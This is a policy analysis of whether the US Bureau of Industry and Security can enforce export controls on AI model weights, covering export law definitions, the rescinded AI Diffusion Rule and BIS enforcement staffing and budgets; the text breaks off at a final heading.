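# Can the Bureau of Industry and Security Enforce Export Controls on AI Model Weights?

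## Model weights, export law and the bureau that enforces it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It decides who may export them and pursues people who do so without permission. Its best-known recent cases concern hardware, such as AI chips and the machines that make chips. Since January 2025 the US government has also tried to bring model weights, the files of numbers that make an AI model work, under the same system. BIS wrote its first rule for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, that month but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In November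 2026 BIS removed the entry for weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Someone can send model weights abroad over the internet without a customs officer seeing them leave, and still keep the original. BIS's ability to notice, prove and punish such a transfer depends first on what kind of thing a weights file is, and then on law, staff and money.

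### What model weights are

An AI model is a very long calculation. Its designers choose the layout, called the architecture, and training then gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs are good. The weights and architecture together make up the entire working model, according to a footnote in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The largest models have trillions of weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

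A computer runs the model by putting an input through the calculation and reading off the result, which doesn't require the developer's help. Someone who has the weights, knows the architecture and can get enough suitable chips can run the model in private for as long as they like. Getting the chips is a real obstacle with the largest models, though running a model takes far fewer of them than training it did. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, states that training takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, and produces a compact file that a competitor could reuse, or sell access to, at almost no extra cost.

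Whoever holds the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting the weights by training a little further on new examples. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests largely through training, so the refusals are often stored in the same file as the rest of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that nobody can recall weights after their release.

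Most people who use AI query a hosted model, sending prompts to the company's servers and getting answers back. They never see the weights, architecture or source code, and the company can log a request, refuse it or close the account. Anthropic responded to the June order by switching off the two models for everyone worldwide, but it could not have remotely disabled a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

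Someone can still copy some of a model's abilities by querying it. In distillation, they send the model a massive number of questions and train a second model on the answers, without needing access to the first model's weights. Lawyers dispute whether answering a query is an export, while handing over the weights is easier to classify as one.

Even a company that offers only hosted access keeps its weights in many places, and someone could copy them from any one. *CloakLM* describes serving a model to the public as spreading the same unchanging file across rented chips, shared data centers and distant sites.

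### What the law treats as an export

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It has something to enforce only if the item is subject to the EAR and the transaction requires a license. The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin anywhere in the world, with a large exception for published software and information. Whether a transaction requires a license depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many items subject to the EAR can go to most countries without a license.

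The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines the basic terms. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". An engineer in Ohio who emails a technical drawing to a customer in Brazil has exported it. A reexport is the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Germany sells a US-made sensor to a buyer in Turkey. If the buyer is also in Germany, the sale is an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

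Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015), a US-origin item that is subject to the EAR remains so no matter how often its owners resell it. Applied to controlled weights, this rule would give BIS authority over a copy of a copy made years later by people who have never dealt with an American company, but finding the copy would be much harder than claiming that authority.

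Under the EAR, a release is an act that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. A foreign person is, roughly, a foreign organization or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A release can happen without the transfer of any object. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, includes reading specifications and hands-on training among its examples, so an engineer who lets a foreign visitor study the plans of a controlled machine has released the technology in them. Letting the visitor glance at the plans is not necessarily a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule, which the Harvard Law Review essay cites, that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything.

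The law treats a release to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a company that shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States has legally exported it to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports FAQs*, the company needs a license only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one.

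An AI laboratory could therefore export its weights simply by letting a foreign researcher on its staff open the file. However, the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write and read), but not object code (the version that a computer executes). Weights do not closely resemble either kind of code. The Harvard Law Review essay treats access to them as "probably" a release of technology, and that uncertainty seems justified.

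An intangible transfer sends software or technology without a physical shipment, whether by download, upload, email, remote access or speech. Sending unclassified software or technology abroad, or storing it there, is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it the whole way and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But anyone who gives out a password or decryption key, knowing that it will release the technology to someone, needs the same authorization as for giving that person the technology. A company could therefore lawfully keep an encrypted copy of controlled weights on a server in Ireland, but sending someone the key in a chat message without the required authorization could be an illegal export.

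### Who does what

BIS splits export controls between two arms, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Export Administration writes the regulations and handles license applications, on which the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each make their own recommendation. Disagreements go up through an interagency process. Export Enforcement, which polices compliance, had 299 positions in July 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony to Congress by Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS.

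The two arms depend on each other more than the chart suggests. Kessler told Congress that enforcement actions rest on assessments and licensing determinations made by technical experts in Export Administration. An agent who finds a suspicious file on a laptop has no case until a qualified person decides that the file needed a license. An engineer can check a chip by comparing its performance figures with the control list, but to check a file of weights, the engineer would first have to identify the model.

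Export Enforcement's special agents are federal law enforcement officers who carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants and serve subpoenas. They can also seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) lists nine field offices, plus agents stationed in fifteen FBI field offices, two Defense Criminal Investigative Service offices and one Homeland Security Investigations office. The sources of their cases include tips from industry, monitoring of overseas buyers and routine review of export documents, which is possible only if the exporter filed them.

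Analysts support the agents by developing leads, vetting foreign buyers and choosing which transactions deserve an end-use check, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)*. An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to verify who receives an exported item and how they use it. BIS also posts export control officers, who are special agents on diplomatic assignment, to trading centers such as Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore. ECRA authorizes investigations abroad, but BIS commits in the EAR to respecting the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, these investigations must depend a good deal on the host government's goodwill.

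BIS agents take criminal cases to the Justice Department, whose attorneys prosecute them. Commerce Department lawyers bring administrative charges, which can end in a fine or the loss of export privileges. BIS can also act against a foreign company without a trial, for instance by placing it on the Entity List, which restricts what it may receive from the United States. At the ports, US Customs and Border Protection officers look for suspicious outgoing cargo to detain, and BIS trains them in what the EAR require.

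The balance among these agencies would probably shift in cases involving model weights. The FBI investigates economic espionage and computer intrusion, so it would likely learn of a break-in at an AI company before BIS did. Customs officers would be involved only if someone carried the weights through an airport on a drive.

### What enforcement needs

An export control works only if a law covers the item, the government can notice a breach and prove it with evidence, and the penalty deters others. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly describes European controls as reliant on governments' ability to detect, investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute violations. It found that many EU states had little experience of investigating or prosecuting such offenses and that the growth of intangible transfers was making this work harder.

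Detecting a breach gets an investigator less far in export control than in other kinds of crime. SIPRI quotes an enforcement official as saying that detection is 90 percent of the work in drug cases but only the start of it in weapons proliferation cases. This is presumably because possessing heroin is itself a crime, whereas a pump, a chip or a file of model weights is lawful in most hands. An investigator therefore has to establish what the item is, where it was going, whether sending it there required a license and, often, what the sender knew.

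The maximum civil fine for an export control violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. David Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that this maximum is too low to deter violations.

Unlike a crate of controlled goods, a file of model weights may not match any entry on a control list and does not pass through a port. A crate's serial number ties it to a buyer, but someone can copy weights and leave the original in place. If an employee leaks the weights for nothing, there is also no sale price to double when calculating a fine.

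In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software, which is also easy to copy, and failed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that argues against closing off access to AI models, takes this as evidence that export controls work reasonably well on material objects that officials can trace and less well on software. The parallel with weights is only partial, because many of the people who had encryption code wanted to spread it, while a company whose whole product is one set of weights has strong commercial reasons to guard them. By guarding them, the company helps BIS enforce its controls, but a university laboratory that wants to publish its model gives BIS no such help.

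## Which model weights BIS can control today

As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of controlled items, covers model weights. In November 2026, BIS removed the entry that had covered them, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters use an item's ECCN to look up which destinations require a license. BIS still has controls based on who will receive the weights and how the recipient will use them, and it can tell a particular company that it needs a license.

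The old entry still matters because BIS could quickly bring back something like it. It also shows how hard it is to define which weights are dangerous enough to control.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS chose to control weights because the rest of a model is harder to keep secret. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), developers often document their architectures and code publicly, and reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training a new set of weights. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion in every foreign country, including allies. It also accepted that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it tried to allow exports of the most advanced weights only for storage under strict security.

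The entry applied to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the entry covered any value a model learns during training, and that later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 7,900 years to reach 10^26, and roughly 32,000 of them would take three months.

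The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. One danger BIS cited is that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts produce weapons, but such a specialized model may take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The entry covered only closed weights, meaning weights the developer had not published. Many closed models built on open ones were also exempt. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a company could train an open model further and keep the result closed, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, the company could have added up to 10^26.

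Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, presumably because controlling them would protect little that people could not already download. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online collection of AI laws, BIS did not control a model if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. The real threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 operations and that number, and it rose whenever someone published a sufficiently better model. The wording did not limit the comparison to American models, so a strong open release from any country could have immediately ended controls on a US company's closed weights.

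An investigator would have found this hard to apply, because showing that a transfer in March needed a license meant identifying the best open model in March and estimating how much computing it would take to match it. The amount needed falls as training methods improve. Companies could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt or classify it themselves, but a company classifying its own model in good faith could easily have reached a different answer from BIS.

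The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad. It treated a data center full of advanced chips subject to the EAR as a kind of plant, and the weights as its product. The weights remained controlled even if someone fine-tuned them or compressed them by storing each number less precisely.

Sending covered weights anywhere in the world required a license, but an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization exempted companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 favored places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the facility met BIS's security conditions. For recipients with headquarters anywhere else, BIS would presume that it should deny the license.

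BIS also anticipated that a company from outside the favored group might rent chips, train a covered model on them and download it. It added a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters. This warned cloud providers that helping such a customer created a substantial risk of an illegal export, and that they might be aiding and abetting it. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that one was needed. A provider that didn't ask would have had trouble claiming later that it didn't know.

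The rule's conditions for approved data-center operators allowed them to offer access to models through an API, an interface that lets customers' software query a hosted model, and to intentionally publish weights. A developer could have avoided the license requirement by publishing its model's weights, though few companies would want to give away their most valuable product.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

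Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a draft rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

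Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress and the head of GAO before the rules take effect, and Congress can then vote to disapprove them. Commerce answered that the announcement, a press release, was only a first step and merely told the public how BIS intended to use its discretion.

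GAO rejected that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12. It reasoned that the instruction applied to every company under the rule, was forward-looking, and was definitive, since Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It found nothing final to review in the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect.

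Sending covered weights abroad without a license still violated the rule, although BIS had publicly promised to ignore such violations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. It also cited General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. A later administration could in theory charge a company over a transfer made in 2026, but the company's reliance on BIS's announcement would be a strong defense.

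BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through a regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026 and also introduced new controls on chips in overseas data centers. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) announces the rule's formal rescission but does not mention weights. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. BIS kept two parts of the rule, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its control on certain foreign-made chips. The regulation is an interim final rule open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still revise it.

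### The powers that remain

Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR after the entry's removal. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the control list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most of the world without a license. Most closed weights are presumably EAR99 now. Exporters still need a license to send EAR99 items to a few embargoed destinations, such as Cuba and North Korea, and in some other circumstances listed in Part 744 of the EAR.

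Some license requirements depend on end use. An exporter who knows that weights will help someone develop or produce biological weapons needs a license regardless of the destination. Similar controls apply to chemical and nuclear weapons, missiles and the work of certain countries' military intelligence services. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from evidence that the exporter deliberately avoided learning the facts. A company that sells a general-purpose model to an ordinary-looking customer will usually have no such knowledge.

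Other controls concern end users. For many companies on the Entity List, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, which would include EAR99 weights. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending such restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, mainly affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. BIS then suspended the rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary can often receive weights that its parent could not.

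BIS can also send an is-informed letter before anyone breaks a general rule. Several sections of Part 744 let it notify a person that a specified export requires a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a prohibited use or user. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The letter does not depend on a list entry or a computing threshold, so BIS can use it for a single model of any size. The Commerce Department used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026, when ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations.

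Section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817) offers another legal basis. It requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain other controls. The Commerce Department must then control their export. The statute allows Commerce to begin with interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a license.

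The process for identifying these technologies must consider their development in other countries, the likely effect of controls on research in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. It must also include a public comment period. A company whose weights were placed under an interim control could argue that the government had to finish this process first, since the statute provides for controls on technology that the process has identified. The Commerce Department could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they always had to wait for public comment. Both arguments are reasonable, though the company's seems closer to the statute's wording.

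A letter helps enforcement because its recipient cannot plausibly claim not to have known about the license requirement. But it covers far fewer people than a list entry, which binds everyone, including thieves. A letter binds the company that received it, and it is much less clear that it binds a hacker or a departing employee who has never seen it. Either may still be guilty of other crimes. A competitor with an equally capable model is also free to export that model until BIS sends a second letter.

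If BIS wanted a general control again, it could probably impose one quickly, because ECRA lets it issue a final rule without first inviting comments. BIS relied on that authority when it extended the suspension for affiliates. It would still have to work out which weights to cover.

None of this determines when using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. But it has taken the position that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. On that view, a company that only lets foreign customers query its model has not exported the weights.

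### Publication and encryption

Two provisions in Part 734 of the EAR put many transfers of weights outside BIS's control, regardless of what is on the control list. Under the first, the published exclusion in section 734.7, unclassified software or technology is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a website open to everyone, placing it in a public library, or distributing it without limit at an open conference is enough. The publisher can charge for it as long as anyone who wants it can buy it.

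The condition about further dissemination keeps some models that people loosely call open from counting as published. If a laboratory reviews each request for its weights and forbids approved users to pass them on, it has probably not published them, because it has shared them only with selected people. A license that lets everyone copy the weights but bans certain uses is a closer case, because the condition concerns limits on dissemination, not on use.

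The exclusion also covers some material before it becomes public. A researcher can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organizers if the researcher intends to make it public once it is accepted. Someone could plausibly stretch this to cover weights that accompany a scientific paper, although the provision seems to have been written for ordinary academic exchange.

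Section 734.7 does not require the publisher to own the material or have permission to release it. If a thief posted a company's weights on a public site, later downloaders could therefore argue that the weights were published and that BIS no longer had authority over them. The thief would have a weaker argument, especially about any copies sent abroad before the posting. BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material. Since 2020 it has kept control of certain files for making firearms even when someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. This is a useful precedent for controlling open weights, but it covers a narrow category of files that is easy to describe.

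The second provision, section 734.18, is the carve-out for encrypted transfer and storage. It applies only if the exporter meets all of these conditions:

- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, so that it stays encrypted all the way from the sender's security boundary to the intended recipient's, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a named federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, along with official guidance on matters such as key management, or is at least as effective.
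- Nobody intentionally stores the material in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the carve-out is useful for backups. Data passing through a country on its way across the internet does not count as stored there. A foreign data-center employee who can copy the encrypted file but cannot decrypt it has not received an export.

These conditions are easier to meet when storing weights than when running a model. A computer generally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the protection is no longer end to end if a foreign cloud provider has the key or can read the decrypted weights. A developer that serves customers from rented chips abroad therefore can't count on the carve-out the way a developer storing an encrypted archive can.

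### Four transfers

If a company posts its weights on a public site for anyone to download and pass on, the published exclusion applies and BIS cannot require a license. This was also true while ECCN 4E091 existed. If the company gives a foreign partner a copy before the release, that transfer is an export of unpublished weights and may need a license.

The law is less certain if BIS sends the company an is-informed letter before the planned release. The company could argue that published weights are outside the EAR, and BIS could answer that the weights were still unpublished at upload. The First Amendment might also apply. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. A court would be more likely to take that argument seriously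 for a public release than for a private sale.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco encrypts its weights and stores a backup in a rented data center in Finland, keeping the only key in California. If the encryption is strong enough, this is not an export, even if a letter from BIS requires a license to export the same weights. A backup stored in Shanghai would not qualify for this exclusion, however strong the encryption, but the developer would need a license only if some other control applied.

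A company that sends model weights to its own foreign subsidiary, in a form the subsidiary can use, is exporting them. The EAR have no general exemption for transfers within a corporate family. While ECCN 4E091 was on the list, a US developer could have used the license exception to send covered weights to its subsidiary in London or Mumbai if the storage there was secure enough, but not to one in Shanghai. Today the weights are probably EAR99, so the developer can generally send them to Shanghai without a license unless it has received a letter from BIS or knows of a prohibited end use or end user. The developer's own commercial caution is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the EAR.

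Finally, suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa opens the weights at the company's office in San Francisco. If weights count as technology, inspecting them is a deemed export to India. Under the current rules, that would not normally require a license, because none is normally needed to send EAR99 technology to India. ECCN 4E091 would have made little difference for most staff, since BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States and the other favored places. The exemption did not depend on nationality, so it covered a Chinese citizen in the same job, but releasing the weights to a visiting student or a short-term contractor could have required a license. An is-informed letter can be much stricter, because BIS can write it to cover every foreign person, including the company's own researchers.

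## Enforcement staff and money

BIS's enforcement staff has grown for more than a decade, but Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that would mean tens of thousands of staff, but the budget he was defending would pay for 669.

### How the staff grew

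The most careful outside account is the June 2025 audit by GAO. Its auditors collected BIS's funding and staffing figures for fiscal years 2013 to 2024, read its budget requests and interviewed officials at BIS and the three departments that help review licenses. They then compared BIS's planning with a guide from the federal government's personnel office. (A federal fiscal year starts in October and takes its name from the year in which it ends.)

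GAO counted funded positions, including vacant ones. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, an increase of 44 percent, while Export Administration went from 217 to 218. More than half of BIS's growth went to a new office that looks for risky foreign technology in US supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, about 9 percent, and the vacancies were spread evenly across the bureau.

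Export Administration has barely grown, which is a problem for enforcement too, because agents rely on its experts to determine whether an item needed a license. BIS made 2,222 of these determinations in 2013 and 3,411 in 2023, with almost the same number of positions.

GAO's main criticism was that BIS could not show how many people it needed. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, to cover fiscal 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017. Officials could not confirm whether anyone had used it after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In March 2024 BIS wrote a new assessment that called for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the numbers came from a staffing model but did not provide the model.

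BIS officials said that unstable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead, which is understandable given their budgets since then. But without a long-term plan, it is hard to estimate what a new control would cost to enforce. The workload measures GAO published count licenses, end-use checks and the like, but not the hours each one takes, and they do not separate intangible transfers from shipments. Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation that it write such a plan.

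### What Congress has paid for

BIS's budget has risen since the audit, but by much less than BIS wanted. The 2024 figures below come from BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), the later enforcement figures from Kessler's testimony, and the later bureau-wide totals from the law firm Torres Trade Law.

| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Export Enforcement | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
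| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

Torres Trade Law puts enforcement's part of the 2027 request at about $255 million. The gap may come from how each source divides up overhead.

BIS nearly lost funding in 2025. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, April 2, 2025) reported that the White House budget office had withheld $20 million of emergency funding, or 10.5 percent of BIS's budget. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee both challenged the office's authority to do so. The dispute was about fiscal 2025, not the current request, which the White House supports. Export Enforcement seems to have avoided a large cut, since Peters gives its 2025 funding as $87 million.

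For fiscal 2026 BIS asked for $303 million, an increase of $112 million over 2024. The House funding bill included a big increase (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). Congress eventually provided an extra $44 million, according to a letter in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged appropriators to grant the next request in full.

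The request for fiscal 2027 is $450 million. The House figure matches it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's figure is $414.2 million, 76 percent more than in 2026. As of early December 2026, neither is law and BIS is running on stopgap funding, which usually keeps agencies at about the previous year's rate of spending. BIS therefore probably can't hire hundreds of agents until Congress passes a full-year bill. A large increase is likely because the two figures are close, but last year's House bill was a poor guide to what BIS finally got.

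### Positions and people

Many Export Enforcement staff are not investigators. When it had 247 positions, about 150 of its staff were criminal investigators, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The others included analysts and people in a small office that stops US companies from joining foreign boycotts. Kessler's 299 is also a count of positions, and Kessler did not say in his testimony how many investigators there were. The number is presumably above 150, because BIS has hired some agents since the earlier count.

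Those agents had an average of 23 cases each in 2025, while agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who work on similar export cases typically have 6 to 10. BIS told Congress that the heavy load kept its agents from addressing many potential violations, and that 193 more agents would bring the average down to that range. This is roughly right if the total number of cases stays the same, since 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases, and 343 agents would have about 10 each. But part of the reason for hiring more agents was to find more cases, which would raise the average.

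A year later BIS raised its request from 193 additional agents to 290. Some of the increase is for posts abroad. BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in mid-2025, including in Beijing, Dubai and Helsinki. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 in 2026, and the new request would raise it to 65.

BIS has also been losing staff. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April on licensing delays and staff departures. According to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff*, Bloomberg analyzed personnel data, agency records and LinkedIn profiles and found that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, a 19 percent reduction. That percentage is consistent with GAO's figures, which imply that BIS had about 533 employees at the end of fiscal 2024.

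If Bloomberg's count is right, BIS had about 430 people left that spring. The 2027 request totals 1,077 positions, and subtracting the new ones leaves about 630 for 2026, so nearly a third of those may have been empty. Many of the vacancies were probably new jobs that BIS had not had time to fill. Still, an agency with 200 vacancies would take a while to turn another large budget increase into working agents.

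It is less clear how many of the people who left were agents. Turnover among the staff who write rules and review licenses was nearly 20 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that Matt Borman, BIS's longtime expert on dual-use regulations, was one of the first to leave. Lawyers said in May 2025 that the departures hadn't necessarily reduced enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025).

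Senator Warren asked BIS in July 2026 how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many it had replaced. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also mentions a loss of about 20 percent, but that figure is for the whole Commerce Department.

Losing rule-writers may matter less than losing agents in ordinary smuggling cases, but it could matter more for model weights, because BIS removed its list entry for them in November 2026 and would need experienced people to write a new one.

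### Forensics, cloud evidence and AI expertise

Very little of the new money is clearly meant for the skills that a case about model weights would need. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that nearly $152 million would pay for the 290 agents and 23 support specialists. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), a law firm's summary of the request, lists another 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. The positions total 370, which matches the growth Kessler described, so the 40 new overseas officers must be among the 290 agents.

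None of these positions is specifically for digital forensics, evidence from cloud providers or AI, though BIS could fill some of them with people who have experience in those areas. The agents and support specialists would cost about $485,000 per position. This is well above a federal salary and presumably includes equipment, training and office space, and possibly forensic tools.

BIS knows that intangible transfers need different methods. In its 2026 budget request, it wrote that they require "extra scrutiny" and listed computer forensics among the ways to detect them. But its table of proposed increases included only $106 million for Export Enforcement, mostly for agents, and $6 million for engineers, with no separate amount for forensics.

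The 2027 request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts in Export Administration, who are the most likely source of AI expertise. They would decide whether items needed a license and testify in criminal cases. In a case about model weights, one of them might have to explain to a jury what the file does and show that it met the terms of a control.

They would also have to cover chips, sensors, chemicals and machine tools. In 2025, 33 technical staff gave technical opinions to about 150 agents, or one for every four or five. Adding 38 technical staff and 290 agents would bring the totals to 71 and about 440, or one for about every six. Unless BIS has already hired more engineers, agents would have a harder time getting a technical opinion than they did in 2025. BIS said in 2025 that it wanted "engineers, chemists, biologists". Such hires might help with biological AI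 models, but they wouldn't necessarily know how to examine one.

BIS also has software specialists in its supply-chain office, whose staff analyze hardware and software and investigate cyber threats. They could perhaps advise on a weights case, but Kessler told Congress that the office was heavily focused on its connected-vehicle rule, and he asked for no increase in its budget.

None of this would matter much if BIS had only one or two cases involving model weights, because it could borrow experts from the FBI or a national laboratory. A general control covering many developers would be harder to enforce with borrowed experts.

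### Whether agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), the law firm Sheppard Mullin's analysis of the funding request, quotes him as saying agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost each year.

Recent figures mostly do not support this. Peters told Congress that Export Enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, 2.2 times its funding. Adding $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution raises the ratio to 3.2. But a forfeiture is not a fine, and restitution compensates victims, so even this good year falls short of what Lutnick described. In fiscal 2024, BIS reported a little over $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines, or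 about 13 cents for every dollar spent on enforcement.

Lutnick may have been using a longer-term average. BIS calculated that each agent had generated an average of over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. The 2027 request comes to about $524,000 per new agent, including support staff, so at that average each new agent would bring in roughly six times what they cost.

A few huge cases skew the average. The case against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE brought $1.19 billion in penalties, and the one against the disk-drive maker Seagate brought $300 million. The pattern has continued in fiscal 2026. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months, according to Sheppard Mullin, and $252 million of that came from a single settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

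Tripling the number of agents would not triple the number of companies like Applied Materials that have broken the law. BIS can fairly reply that overloaded agents leave good cases untouched, so the first few dozen hires might well bring in more in fines than they cost, but the 290th seems unlikely to. Fines would also eventually fall if enforcement deterred companies as intended.

Revenue is also a bad way to judge enforcement on model weights. Since the largest civil fines depend on the value of the transaction, an agency trying to maximize fines would go after companies that sell expensive hardware. It would have little reason to spend years pursuing an engineer who gave weights away, even if that were BIS's most important case. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* gives a better reason for the increase, which is that the new officers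 would address the theft of American innovation.

### Guidance and licensing

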